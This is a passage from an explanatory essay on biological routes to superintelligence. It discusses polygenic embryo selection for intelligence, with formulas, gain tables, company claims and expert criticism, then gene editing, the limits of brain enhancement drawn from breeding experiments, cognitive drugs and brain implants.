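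The history of physics gives Deutsch some support. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that an AI model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Humans developed it 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, with essentially the same brains as people had in his time. At a million times normal speed, 228 years would pass in about two hours. But physicists also used that time to experiment with electricity and magnetism and to measure Mercury's orbit, which didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Without those results, a sped-up Newton would have had little reason to look for a new theory.

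## Selecting and editing genomes for intelligence

The genetic routes to weak superintelligence aim to give a child a better brain rather than a faster one. American companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence, but researchers have only calculated what editing embryos for intelligence might do. Both methods rely on predicting intelligence from DNA, and most of the disagreement is about how accurate those predictions are.

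### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The estimates come from a genome-wide association study, in which researchers read the DNA of a great many people who have also taken a test. At each of the millions of places where people's genomes differ, the researchers estimate how much the average test result rises or falls with each copy of a particular variant. That estimate becomes the variant's weight in the score.

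Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, define the score as the number of copies of each variant times its weight, added up over all the variants:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here *x* is the number of copies and *w* is the weight. For example, a score might use three variants, worth +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.4. A sibling with none of the first, one of the second and two of the third scores −0.1, half a point lower. Real scores use many more variants. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, by the American screening company Herasight, describes weights for about 7.3 million variants in the company's disease scores.

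To use a score, a couple goes through IVF and a clinic removes a few cells from each embryo. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells and calculates each embryo's score, and the couple decides which embryo to transfer to the womb. They can choose only among the embryos they have, because the procedure doesn't alter any DNA.

Geneticists measure a score's accuracy by the share of variation between people that it explains. One of the two most predictive public scores for cognitive traits explains about 5% of the variation in adult intelligence, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*.

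### The expected gain

The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with choosing at random, is

gain = Eₙ × s

*Eₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal curve, which has an average of 0 and an SD of 1. It depends only on the number of embryos. The other term, *s*, is the SD of the predicted trait among embryos from the same couple. Siblings have about half the genetic variance of the whole population, and an SD is the square root of a variance. For a score that explains a share *R²* of the population's variation in IQ, this gives

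s = 15 × √(R²/2)

A score that explains 10% therefore has an *s* of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. *Eₙ* for ten embryos is 1.54, so the best of ten should be about 5 points above the average of the ten.

Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman made the best-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They used an *s* of 7.5 points, which gives the figures in the last column below.

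| Embryos | *Eₙ* | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 19% | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Adding embryos brings diminishing returns: going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, because each further improvement requires a much rarer embryo. The accuracy of the genetic score matters more, although the gain grows with the square root of the variation the score explains, so doubling the gain requires explaining four times as much variation.

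Shulman and Bostrom's assumption was optimistic. By the same formula, an *s* of 7.5 corresponds to a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, ten times as much as the public one. A score made only from common variants cannot explain more variation than those variants jointly account for. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen puts that ceiling at a little over 33%, which would give a gain of 9 points from ten embryos. With the lower estimate of about 20% from British birth cohorts, the gain would be about 7 points. Going higher would require rare variants, or better measurements of intelligence than the short tests in most large studies.

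Even so, Shulman and Bostrom expected a single round of selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over fifty years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the research institute where Shulman had been a fellow. They thought much larger changes might follow if laboratories could grow eggs and sperm from stem cells.

### An early test on simulated embryos

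Karavani and colleagues checked the formula against real genomes. They took DNA and test results from 919 young Greek men, combined the genomes in 500 random pairs, and simulated ten offspring for each pair. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. With ten embryos, the top-scoring one was about 3 points above the average of its siblings. With five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, it was about 2.5 points above. They estimated that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten, but they used a rough approximation to *Eₙ*. The exact values in the table give 2.1 times.

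Results would also vary widely around the average. Suppose a future score explained 15% of the variation, and the score and the parents' own IQs together captured everything genes contribute. Karavani and colleagues calculate that for average parents, the best of ten embryos would grow up to have an IQ of about 106, give or take 19. The child would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below 100. Environment and chance would still make large differences between siblings.

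No one could check this on children who had been through selection, so the researchers used height in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Their genetic score for height explained about 24% of the variation in height, far more than any public IQ score explains of the variation in IQ. But in most of the families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

### What companies offer, and how accurate it is

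By late 2026 several companies were selling predictions of intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that one of them, Nucleus Genomics, screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that Herasight screens for IQ, height and longevity.

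Nucleus's September 2026 model has one of the highest reported accuracies for comparing siblings. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and that it explained about 19% of the variation in intelligence. Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, but a couple who didn't use the score would be unlikely to pick the lowest-scoring one. The projected advantage over an average embryo is 7.2 points, which matches the table.

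Nucleus tested siblings, which is very important because a score built by comparing strangers can pick up differences between families as well as genetic effects. Parents who carry variants linked to education may also provide a home that helps children learn, and some of the home's effect will then be attributed to the variants. Mate choice can also distort the score. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev gives the example of tall people who tend to marry thin people. Their children inherit both sets of variants, so variants that affect only weight appear to affect height.

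Embryos from one couple have the same parents and would grow up in the same home, so these family differences can't help to rank them. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* tested how much the differences matter in 4,968 families by adding the parents' polygenic scores to the analysis. Scores for cognitive ability and educational attainment still predicted the child's IQ, but less strongly. A score for non-cognitive traits linked to education no longer had a detectable effect. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that scores can explain up to 18% of differences in cognitive and educational outcomes between unrelated people, but that figure would overstate their value to a couple choosing among ten embryos.

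One remedy is to estimate the weights from family data. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* finds that scores built this way are less distorted. Another is to keep the ordinary weights and test the score on siblings, as Nucleus did.

Gusev is still sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he simulated 100,000 families using the best accuracy he thought such a score could ever reach, and found that choosing among ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points. By the formula, that corresponds to a score explaining about 14% of the variation. Nucleus's projection is higher than what Gusev considers the limit.

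Some of the gap could come from how researchers measure accuracy. UK Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, another commercial score had a correlation of 0.355 with the test, explaining about 13% of the variation. Correcting for the test's unreliability raises the estimated correlation with underlying ability to about 0.456, or 21% of the variation, and raises the projected gain from ten embryos from 5.8 to 7.4 points. The correction is reasonable because genes affect ability, not luck on a short test, but it relies on a good estimate of how noisy the test is. The score's developers also keep their algorithm secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

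Real couples would gain less than these figures, because many embryos never become babies. *PEStimate*, which describes an online calculator for disease screening, found that earlier models had overestimated the benefits by ignoring this. The same applies to intelligence. If each of ten embryos had a 40% chance of leading to a birth, the child would on average be the best of about four, and Nucleus's 7.2 points would fall to about 4.5. Clinics also grade embryos by how healthy they look under a microscope, and the embryo with the highest genetic score for intelligence may not be the most likely to survive.

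Ancestry reduces the gain further for many people. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, the geneticist Porneso (2026) explains that most studies used people of European descent, so the scores are noisier for everyone else. Scores can also become outdated. Porneso imagines a score for educational achievement based on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about women today because women's opportunities were so different then. Companies score embryos using weights estimated from adults, and nobody can test in advance how well those weights will predict outcomes for people who grow up decades later.

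Professional bodies have mostly rejected the companies' claims. Porneso quotes a December 2025 statement by the American Society for Reproductive Medicine that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of this kind of screening. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. Radar Digital reports that the division found no evidence that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The division's finding is compatible with a real but small gain, because a score can raise the average outcome across thousands of couples even if it often picks the wrong embryo for a given couple.

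Sky News' *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* explains that Britain limits embryo screening to fatal or life-limiting conditions, while the United States does not. There is also no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may sell it, according to Live Science (2026).

If Nucleus is right, selection from ten embryos would move an average child to roughly the top third of the population. That might matter to the child, but it would not produce anyone beyond the present human range. Very able parents' embryos would have a higher average, but the best of them would still be only a few points above it.

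### Iterated embryo selection

Selection could achieve much more if each round started from the winners of the last one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a way to do this without waiting for children to grow up:

1. Create a batch of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into new eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm from different embryos to make the next batch.
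4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Bostrom assumed that the new eggs and sperm would mature within six months, so ten rounds would take about five years, compared with about 250 for ten ordinary human generations. He expected diminishing returns, so he put the total gain at less than 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and less than 130 after ten.

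Those totals rely on the same optimistic accuracy as Shulman and Bostrom's other figures. With a score that explains 10% of the variation, ten rounds would add at most about 50 points, or about 70 with Nucleus's reported accuracy. Even these gains would require the score to work as well in the last round as in the first, which is unlikely. An association study often flags a variant that has no effect itself but lies near one that does, because people usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Every round shuffles the chromosomes and separates more of the flagged variants from the ones that matter, so the score becomes less accurate. Selection also reduces the differences between embryos, since more of them carry the same favoured variants. Laboratories could update the score's weights only by waiting for people with the new combinations to grow up and measuring their intelligence.

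The missing technology is a way to grow human eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2016, Japanese researchers led by Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs that produced healthy pups. This has been harder with human cells, and by 2025 biologists had reported growing only immature precursors of eggs and sperm from human stem cells.

In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different method. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes. They produced 82 such eggs and fertilised them. About 9% reached the age at which clinics usually transfer embryos, but the eggs had discarded chromosomes more or less at random, so the embryos had the wrong set. The method might help someone who has no eggs to have a child, but because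 it uses up one donated egg for each new egg, it would not give a laboratory the unlimited supply that repeated selection needs.

A reliable supply of eggs would also improve ordinary embryo selection, which SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes as limited by the number of embryos. But more eggs alone would have a limited effect. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one SD. The formula gives a similar answer for IQ if the score explains 10% of the variation.

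### Editing many variants at once

Editing could in principle give an embryo every favourable variant that scientists know of, whereas selection can choose only among the combinations of variants that two parents produce. The usual tool is CRISPR, which uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. A newer version, base editing, changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands.

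Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing several genetic variants in one embryo. They predict that editing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and that of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. They also predict that editing five would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They did not model intelligence, but they think it conceivable that editing could one day target it and produce people many standard deviations from today's average.

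The cholesterol result is a poor guide to intelligence. It is so large because a few rare variants protect strongly against high cholesterol, and almost nobody carries two copies of them. Geneticists have found no variants, common or rare, that raise intelligence by a comparable amount. Visscher and colleagues note that most variants linked to complex traits shift them by less than about 1% of an SD, which for IQ is 0.15 points. If an embryo had one unfavourable copy at each of 100 places in the genome, and each lowered IQ by 0.15 points, correcting all of them would add 15 points. That is about twice the gain Nucleus projects from choosing among ten embryos, but it would require 100 successful edits.

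Editing also requires knowing which variants affect the trait, while selection can rely on markers that have no effect themselves, because an embryo that inherits such a marker usually also inherits the nearby variant that matters. Editing only the marker would achieve nothing. For traits measured on a scale, such as IQ, Visscher and colleagues find that the gain shrinks in proportion to the share of wrong targets, so if half of the 100 targets were wrong, the 15 points would fall to 7.5. Porneso points out that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, which makes the real causes difficult to identify.

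Each extra edit also adds a risk of damage. If each of 100 edits had a 1% chance of altering DNA somewhere else, about 63% of embryos would have at least one unintended change. Some of these changes might be harmless, but Visscher and colleagues expect such mutations to be harmful on average. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) describes another danger, mosaicism, in which some of an embryo's cells carry an edit and others do not. A clinic that tested a few cells could miss a problem in the rest.

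Variants often affect several traits, and researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is. SynBioBeta reports Herasight's finding that trade-offs are rare, and that embryos chosen for a low risk of schizophrenia also tend to have a lower risk of depression. Visscher and colleagues warn that variants which protect against one disease can raise the risk of another, and that large changes are more likely to be harmful. Both could be right, because Herasight studied combinations of variants that occur in living, mostly healthy people, whereas an embryo with hundreds of edits might have a combination that nobody has ever had.

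Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants could become technically possible in about thirty years, but they stress that its safety is highly uncertain. Shai Carmi, who worked on the 2019 simulation study, disagreed with their emphasis. In *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argue that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Their doubts about editing against disease apply even more strongly to intelligence, because the predicted effects are largest for diseases.

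### Embryo-editing ventures and the law

The only widely known births from edited embryos caused a scandal. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. He went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium.

Private interest has since returned. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would research embryo editing, both with the stated purpose of preventing disease. Nucleus has also linked editing to its existing business. It had a role in a study in which Dieter Egli's team used base editing on human embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. The company then described itself as "a natural pathway for eventually bringing technologies like this into clinical care".

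The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticises the press for reporting the "startling precision" of Egli's edits before other scientists had reviewed them. Earlier attempts with ordinary CRISPR had often damaged the embryos' chromosomes, so greater precision would be progress. But Egli's team edited variants that affect disease risk, and accurately editing a few well-understood variants is much easier than editing hundreds whose effects are barely measurable.

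These ventures can do research more easily than they can produce children. Heritable editing is illegal in scores of countries, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Briefly Noted*, and an international treaty also prohibits it. Britain and Canada both forbid it (*Designing babies*, 2025). Since 2015, the US Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's budget to stop the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but privately funded laboratory work remains legal in many states. A company could therefore refine the technique in America and look for a more permissive country to use it in, although it would still have to show that the children would be safe. Smith and Hunt oppose any use for at least ten years, partly because they see little medical need for it.

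### Editing the brains of living adults

Embryo editing cannot help anyone who is already alive. A widely read 2023 LessWrong post, *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, proposed editing genes in adults' brains. Doctors would use tiny fatty particles or modified viruses to deliver editing molecules, which would change many intelligence-linked variants in existing brain cells. If this worked, there would be no need to wait decades for edited children to grow up.

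The first obstacle is delivering the gene editors to neurons. The New World describes Casgevy, a treatment for inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease that regulators in Britain and the United States approved in 2023. Doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them in a laboratory and put them back. They can check the cells first, and the edited cells multiply once returned. Doctors cannot remove the brain's 86 billion neurons, and mature neurons do not divide, so the editors would have to reach each one inside the skull. The blood–brain barrier, a tightly sealed layer of cells around the brain's blood vessels, keeps out most large particles. Injecting the editors directly into the brain avoids the barrier but reaches only the tissue near the needle.

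Each neuron would also need many edits. If the treatment reached half of the neurons and made half of the intended changes in each, it would make only a quarter of the intended changes. A second dose might help, but after the first, the immune system often attacks the viruses and bacterial proteins that editors use. Visscher and colleagues consider it an open question whether editing people after birth will ever work for traits that involve very many genes, particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

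Safety is harder to ensure in a living person's brain than in an embryo because a bad result can't be discarded. Even if editing seriously damaged only one neuron in a million, that would be about 86,000 neurons. The brain could probably survive losing that many, but some of its other cells divide, and a stray edit in one of those could start a tumour.

It is also unclear how much even perfect editing would raise an adult's intelligence. Some variants probably affect intelligence by guiding how the brain grows before birth and in childhood, so editing them in an adult would be too late. Others may affect how synapses work throughout life, so editing them could still help. Association studies cannot separate the two groups, because they only compare people who have carried their variants since conception. The gain that a score predicts for an embryo is therefore an upper limit for an adult,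 and the adult's actual gain could be far smaller.

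## How far a biological brain could be improved

The gains from embryo selection may be small more because today's genetic scores are limited than because the brain has little room to improve. If geneticists knew which variants raise intelligence and could choose them all, the limit would depend on how many improvements remain and whether they could work together in one brain.

### The case for a great deal of room

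Stephen Hsu, a physicist who works on genomics, estimates in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that about 10,000 genetic variants account for the ordinary differences in intelligence between people. Each has a small effect, and the effects mostly add up. He concludes that existing variants could combine to produce someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. He guesses that von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average, which would make him one in a billion.

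Suppose that at each of the 10,000 places, 10% of people have the unfavourable version. The average person then has 1,000 unfavourable versions, and the SD is 30. Someone like von Neumann would have 180 fewer, leaving about 820 still to correct. Correcting all 1,000 in an average person would be a gain of about 33 SD. The chance of such a person being born naturally is 0.9^10,000, or about 1 in 10^458.

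Hsu's figure is about 100 SD, from a simpler calculation that ignores how common each variant is. Even 33 SD is generous, because the model leaves out the environment. If genes account for half of the variation in intelligence, the gain falls to about 24 SD. The number of variants is also uncertain, because Hsu estimated it by comparing the DNA of several thousand people, and the signal was weaker than the noise. If there were only 1,000 variants, the gain would be about 10 SD before allowing for the environment and about 7 SD after.

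All of this assumes that the effects keep adding up. Hsu's evidence is that relatives' IQs resemble each other roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as expected if the effects simply add. He also argues that evolution favours variants that help on their own, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations that work only together. If two unfavourable variants each have a frequency of 10%, only 1% of people have both, so an interaction between them hardly affects the statistics.

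That last argument means interactions could exist without anyone noticing. They would weaken Hsu's case less than one might expect, because his ideal genome contains no unfavourable versions to interact. At any two places it has both favourable versions, a combination that 81% of people already have. But nobody has ever had all 10,000 favourable versions, and correcting the last hundred places might do much less than correcting the first hundred.

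### What happened when breeders tried

Animal and plant breeders have pushed traits far outside their natural range, and Hsu cites this to support his extrapolation. The longest experiment began at the University of Illinois in 1896, when the chemist Cyril Hopkins started selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley 2007) reports that after 61 generations the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 34 times the original SD. Part of that gap came from the decline in the low line, but the rise in the high line alone eventually reached about 40 SD.

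| Line | Content in 1896 | Content later | Change, in original SDs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 22% | About 40 up | Stopped rising after 2000 |
| High protein | 11% | About 30% | About 18 up | No gain since 1978; tiny seeds |
| Low oil | 4.7% | Too low to measure | About 11 down | Germinated poorly |
| Low protein | 11% | About 4% | About 6 down | Stopped falling; germinated poorly |

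These results make a gain of 20 SD in a complex trait more plausible. They also show that such gains are hard to predict. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, found that extending the trend lines gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least 9 of 12 cases. Dudley reports that progress was much greater than anyone could have predicted. One possible reason is that variants interact. Some have no effect in one genetic background but matter in another, so continued selection can uncover new differences that a genetic score based on today's population would miss.

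Heller (2018), in *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*, shows that protein in the high-protein line had been flat for about forty years, although Hsu quotes a geneticist who believed the high lines were still improving. When breeders began selecting the same line for low protein, its protein content fell quickly, so the plants still had genetic differences. (One of the two new low-protein lines may have crossed with an older one by accident, but protein fell in the other too.) A supply of variants therefore doesn't guarantee further gains.

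Maize may also have had more room to improve than human intelligence does, because a population can gain more if most of its variants are unfavourable at the start. Dudley estimates that only about a quarter of the relevant variants in the original maize were favourable, whereas Hsu thinks the favourable variants for intelligence are already common. Because oil and protein are shares of a kernel, increasing either leaves less room for the rest. In the high-protein line, starch fell from 33% to 23% over about thirty generations.

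Meat chickens are a closer comparison, since their breeders changed a whole animal. On the same feed, a commercial strain from 2005 weighed nearly five times as much at four weeks as a strain unselected since 1957. But Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed 51,000 birds and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, even though farmers had already culled some of the lame ones. *Welfare of broilers on farm* also links fast growth to heart disease. The parent birds grow so fast that farmers have to ration their feed to keep them fertile. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* cautions that growth may not cause lameness directly, because selection also changed the birds' proportions and the way their legs carry weight. Enhancing a brain could also have unintended effects, since selecting chickens for one trait changed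 several others that nobody had chosen.

The chickens' progress is also slowing. Tallentire, Leinonen and Kyriazakis (2018), in *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*, modelled how much a bird can eat and how lean it can become. A bird at the apparent biological maximum would reach slaughter weight in 33 days instead of 34.2. The size of its gut limits how fast it can grow, however many genetic variants for growth it has.

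### Side effects and trade-offs

Variants that raise intelligence may also affect other traits. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons and Bullaughey, 2017) notes that evolution often keeps traits near a middle value. Hsu assumes instead that evolution has pushed intelligence steadily upwards, so the unfavourable variants are mostly harmful ones that it hasn't yet removed. Correcting them should then be fairly safe. But if evolution has kept intelligence near a middle value as a compromise, some variants that lower it must have been useful in other ways.

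Small side effects would become large with this much selection. Suppose a second trait, such as proneness to anxiety, had a genetic correlation of only 0.1 with intelligence. Selecting for intelligence alone until it had risen 20 SD would raise proneness to anxiety by about 2 SD, so the average person would be as anxious as the top one in 44 had been before. Breeders could select against anxiety at the same time, but only if they knew about the link and had a good genetic score for anxiety.

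Some trade-offs arise within thinking itself. In the 1960s the psychologist Alexander Luria described a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits but who found faces hard to remember, because each change of expression looked new to him. Most people recognise a face by ignoring such details. Concentration can also be too strong. Anyone working on a task has to decide when to give up and try something else, so increasing focus would help a person who gives up too soon but harm one who already persists for about the right time.

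If evolution has already balanced two abilities well, improving one further gains less than it loses in the other. A mind improved in every respect at once would then be very unlikely. But the general factor *g*, which links scores on all kinds of mental tests, is hard to explain if strength in one ability usually means weakness in another. Harmful mutations could reconcile *g* with these trade-offs. They damage many abilities together, so people with fewer of them do better at everything, while a brain with none would still face the trade-offs. In that case, the first improvements would strengthen many abilities with little loss in any, but later ones would increasingly weaken some abilities to strengthen others.

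### Why evolution has not already done it

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this objection into a test. Before making an improvement, we should ask why humans haven't already evolved it. A good answer is some evidence that the change is safe, and having no answer is a reason to suspect a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed, evolution could not produce the improvement, or the improvement serves our goals but not reproductive fitness.

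The brain's energy use is their main example of changed conditions. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could have been fatal, but now it would mean eating more. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. A moderate increase in brain growth before birth therefore passes the test. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep do not clearly pass, because sleep has functions besides saving energy, and nobody fully understands them.

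*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) explains that evolution can get stuck where every small change reduces fitness, even if several changes together would help. An engineer could make them all at once. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, so some useful variants may be rare simply because they are fairly new.

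Evolution also favored having surviving children over many of the abilities we value today. Bostrom and colleagues point out that there has been little specific selection for mathematics or literacy. Fairly small changes to the brain might therefore improve both a great deal, perhaps while weakening the sense of smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks, a trade many people would accept.

The test works well for changes like these, but they are all modest. The availability of caesarean sections explains why heads could safely be somewhat bigger, but it is little help in judging a brain 20 SD beyond the average. Going that far would require applying the test again at every stage, and good answers would probably become harder to find as the brain moved further from any that evolution has produced.

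### Energy, size and delay

If an adult needs 2,000 kilocalories a day, the brain uses about 400 of them. Doubling the brain would add roughly one extra meal a day, so food would not be the main limit on its size. The heart would also have to supply more blood, and the body would have to get rid of more heat. If the brain finished growing after birth, it would not have to fit through the birth canal at full size, but childhood would be longer.

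Nerve signals are hard to speed up. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 120 metres a second, and many in the brain are much slower. A brain with eight times the volume would be twice as wide, so signals travelling at the same speed would take twice as long to cross it. Thicker fibres would carry signals faster but take up more space. These limits on size and speed don't rule out a better-organised brain of the usual size.

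A larger brain may not help much. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and about 0.4 in their later chapter. At those values, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score only 5 or 6 IQ points higher on average, and size may not cause all of that difference.

In practice, polygenic scores would probably stop predicting intelligence accurately before selection reached a biological limit. With current or near-current scores, ten rounds of embryo selection would add about 3 to 5 SD at best. That would not reach von Neumann's level if the original parents were average, but it might slightly exceed it if they were 3 SD above average.

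### What extra ability buys

Extra ability still helps people who are already very able. Hsu describes a long-term study of students who scored in roughly the top 1% on a test at 13. By middle age, the highest-scoring subgroup, which he places at 1 in 10,000 or above, had done considerably better than the lowest. Its members were more likely to have earned an advanced degree, published scientific or literary work, gained tenure at a research university or obtained a patent. So there was no sign of a threshold within the top 1% beyond which ability stopped mattering.

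Hsu also cites the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 eminent scientists for a book published in 1952. Their median scores were about 4 standard deviations above average on both verbal and mathematical tests. But Roe chose people who had already succeeded, so her results don't show how many equally able people achieved little. Hsu considers high ability necessary for scientific success but far from sufficient.

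Neither study provides much evidence about people beyond the human range. Both stop at around 4 SD, and some of the outcomes are competitive. If two candidates want one professorship, a slight advantage may decide who gets it without making much difference to what the winner discovers. The studies support the claim that a person at 8 SD would do better than one at 4, but they can't show how much better.

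### One brain and every field

A superintelligence must outperform the best specialists by a wide margin in practically every field. A participant in *SRG 4*, another discussion from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubts that even someone three standard deviations above von Neumann could do this. Such a person might master any one field better than anyone else, but would not have enough time or memory to master them all.

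If there are 200 fields and a gifted person needs ten years to reach the top of one, mastering all of them would take 2,000 years. An enhanced person would have to learn 40 times faster to do it in a 50-year career, while also keeping up with new results in every field. Von Neumann made major contributions to mathematics, physics, computing and game theory, but he did not reach the top of biology, literature or diplomacy.

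One reply is that intelligence means the capacity to learn a field, not existing knowledge of it. Bostrom's example of a Roman child who could learn to do what we do suggests something similar. By that standard, a person who could overtake the specialists in any field after a year or two of study might well count as superintelligent. But the definition is based on performance, and a specialist who already knows a subject will outperform a genius who hasn't studied it yet.

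*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's view that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. A few thousand such people, each specialising in part of what there is to know, would be an extraordinary scientific community and might amount to a collective superintelligence. To be superintelligent on its own, a biological brain would have to learn many times faster than any human has. Neither the breeding experiments nor the studies of gifted students show that more favourable genetic variants would make this possible. An upload could gain the time to learn by running faster, which a biological brain cannot do.

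## Drugs, implants and human–computer teams

Drugs, implants and software work on adults, so their results appear much sooner than those of embryo selection or editing, which take about twenty years to show in the grown adult. Healthy people already use drugs and software to think better, but surgeons have so far given brain implants almost entirely to people with medical conditions.

### Cognitive drugs

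Researchers usually measure a drug's effect in standard deviations (SD), comparing people who took it with people who took a placebo. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials of three prescription stimulants. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, improved performance by about 0.12 SD overall. Methylphenidate, an attention-disorder drug sold under names such as Ritalin, improved it by 0.21 SD, with gains of about 0.4 SD in recall and sustained attention. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. On an IQ scale, 0.12 and 0.21 SD would be about 2 and 3 points, but these trials measured performance on particular tasks shortly after a dose, not general intelligence.

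On harder problems, the drugs may even make people perform worse. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 healthy volunteers to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit under a weight limit. On the same three drugs, they worked longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but their choices were worse. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

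Supplements look no more promising. In *SRG 4*, the researcher Gwern Branwen said he would not be surprised if creatine, a cheap supplement, added 3 IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) later gave it to 123 people for six weeks and estimated a gain of 1 to 2.5 points, which could have been due to chance. Even a 3-point gain would only move someone from an IQ of 145 (about 1 person in 740) to 148 (about 1 in 1,500).

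### How an implant reads and writes

When a neuron fires, its voltage changes for about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. To turn these signals into commands, engineers ask the user to attempt a movement, such as pushing a cursor to the left, while the implant records which neurons fire and how often. A program called a decoder learns which patterns go with which movements, and can then infer what the user is trying to do. The signals drift over days, so users have to recalibrate the decoder regularly.

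Implants can also write to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. In the visual system this makes the person see a flash of light, and in the auditory nerve it makes them hear a sound. The method is crude because the current affects every neuron close to the electrode, whatever its role. Cochlear implants work well enough for many deaf people to follow speech, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that, despite decades of development, everyone who received a retinal implant remained legally blind.

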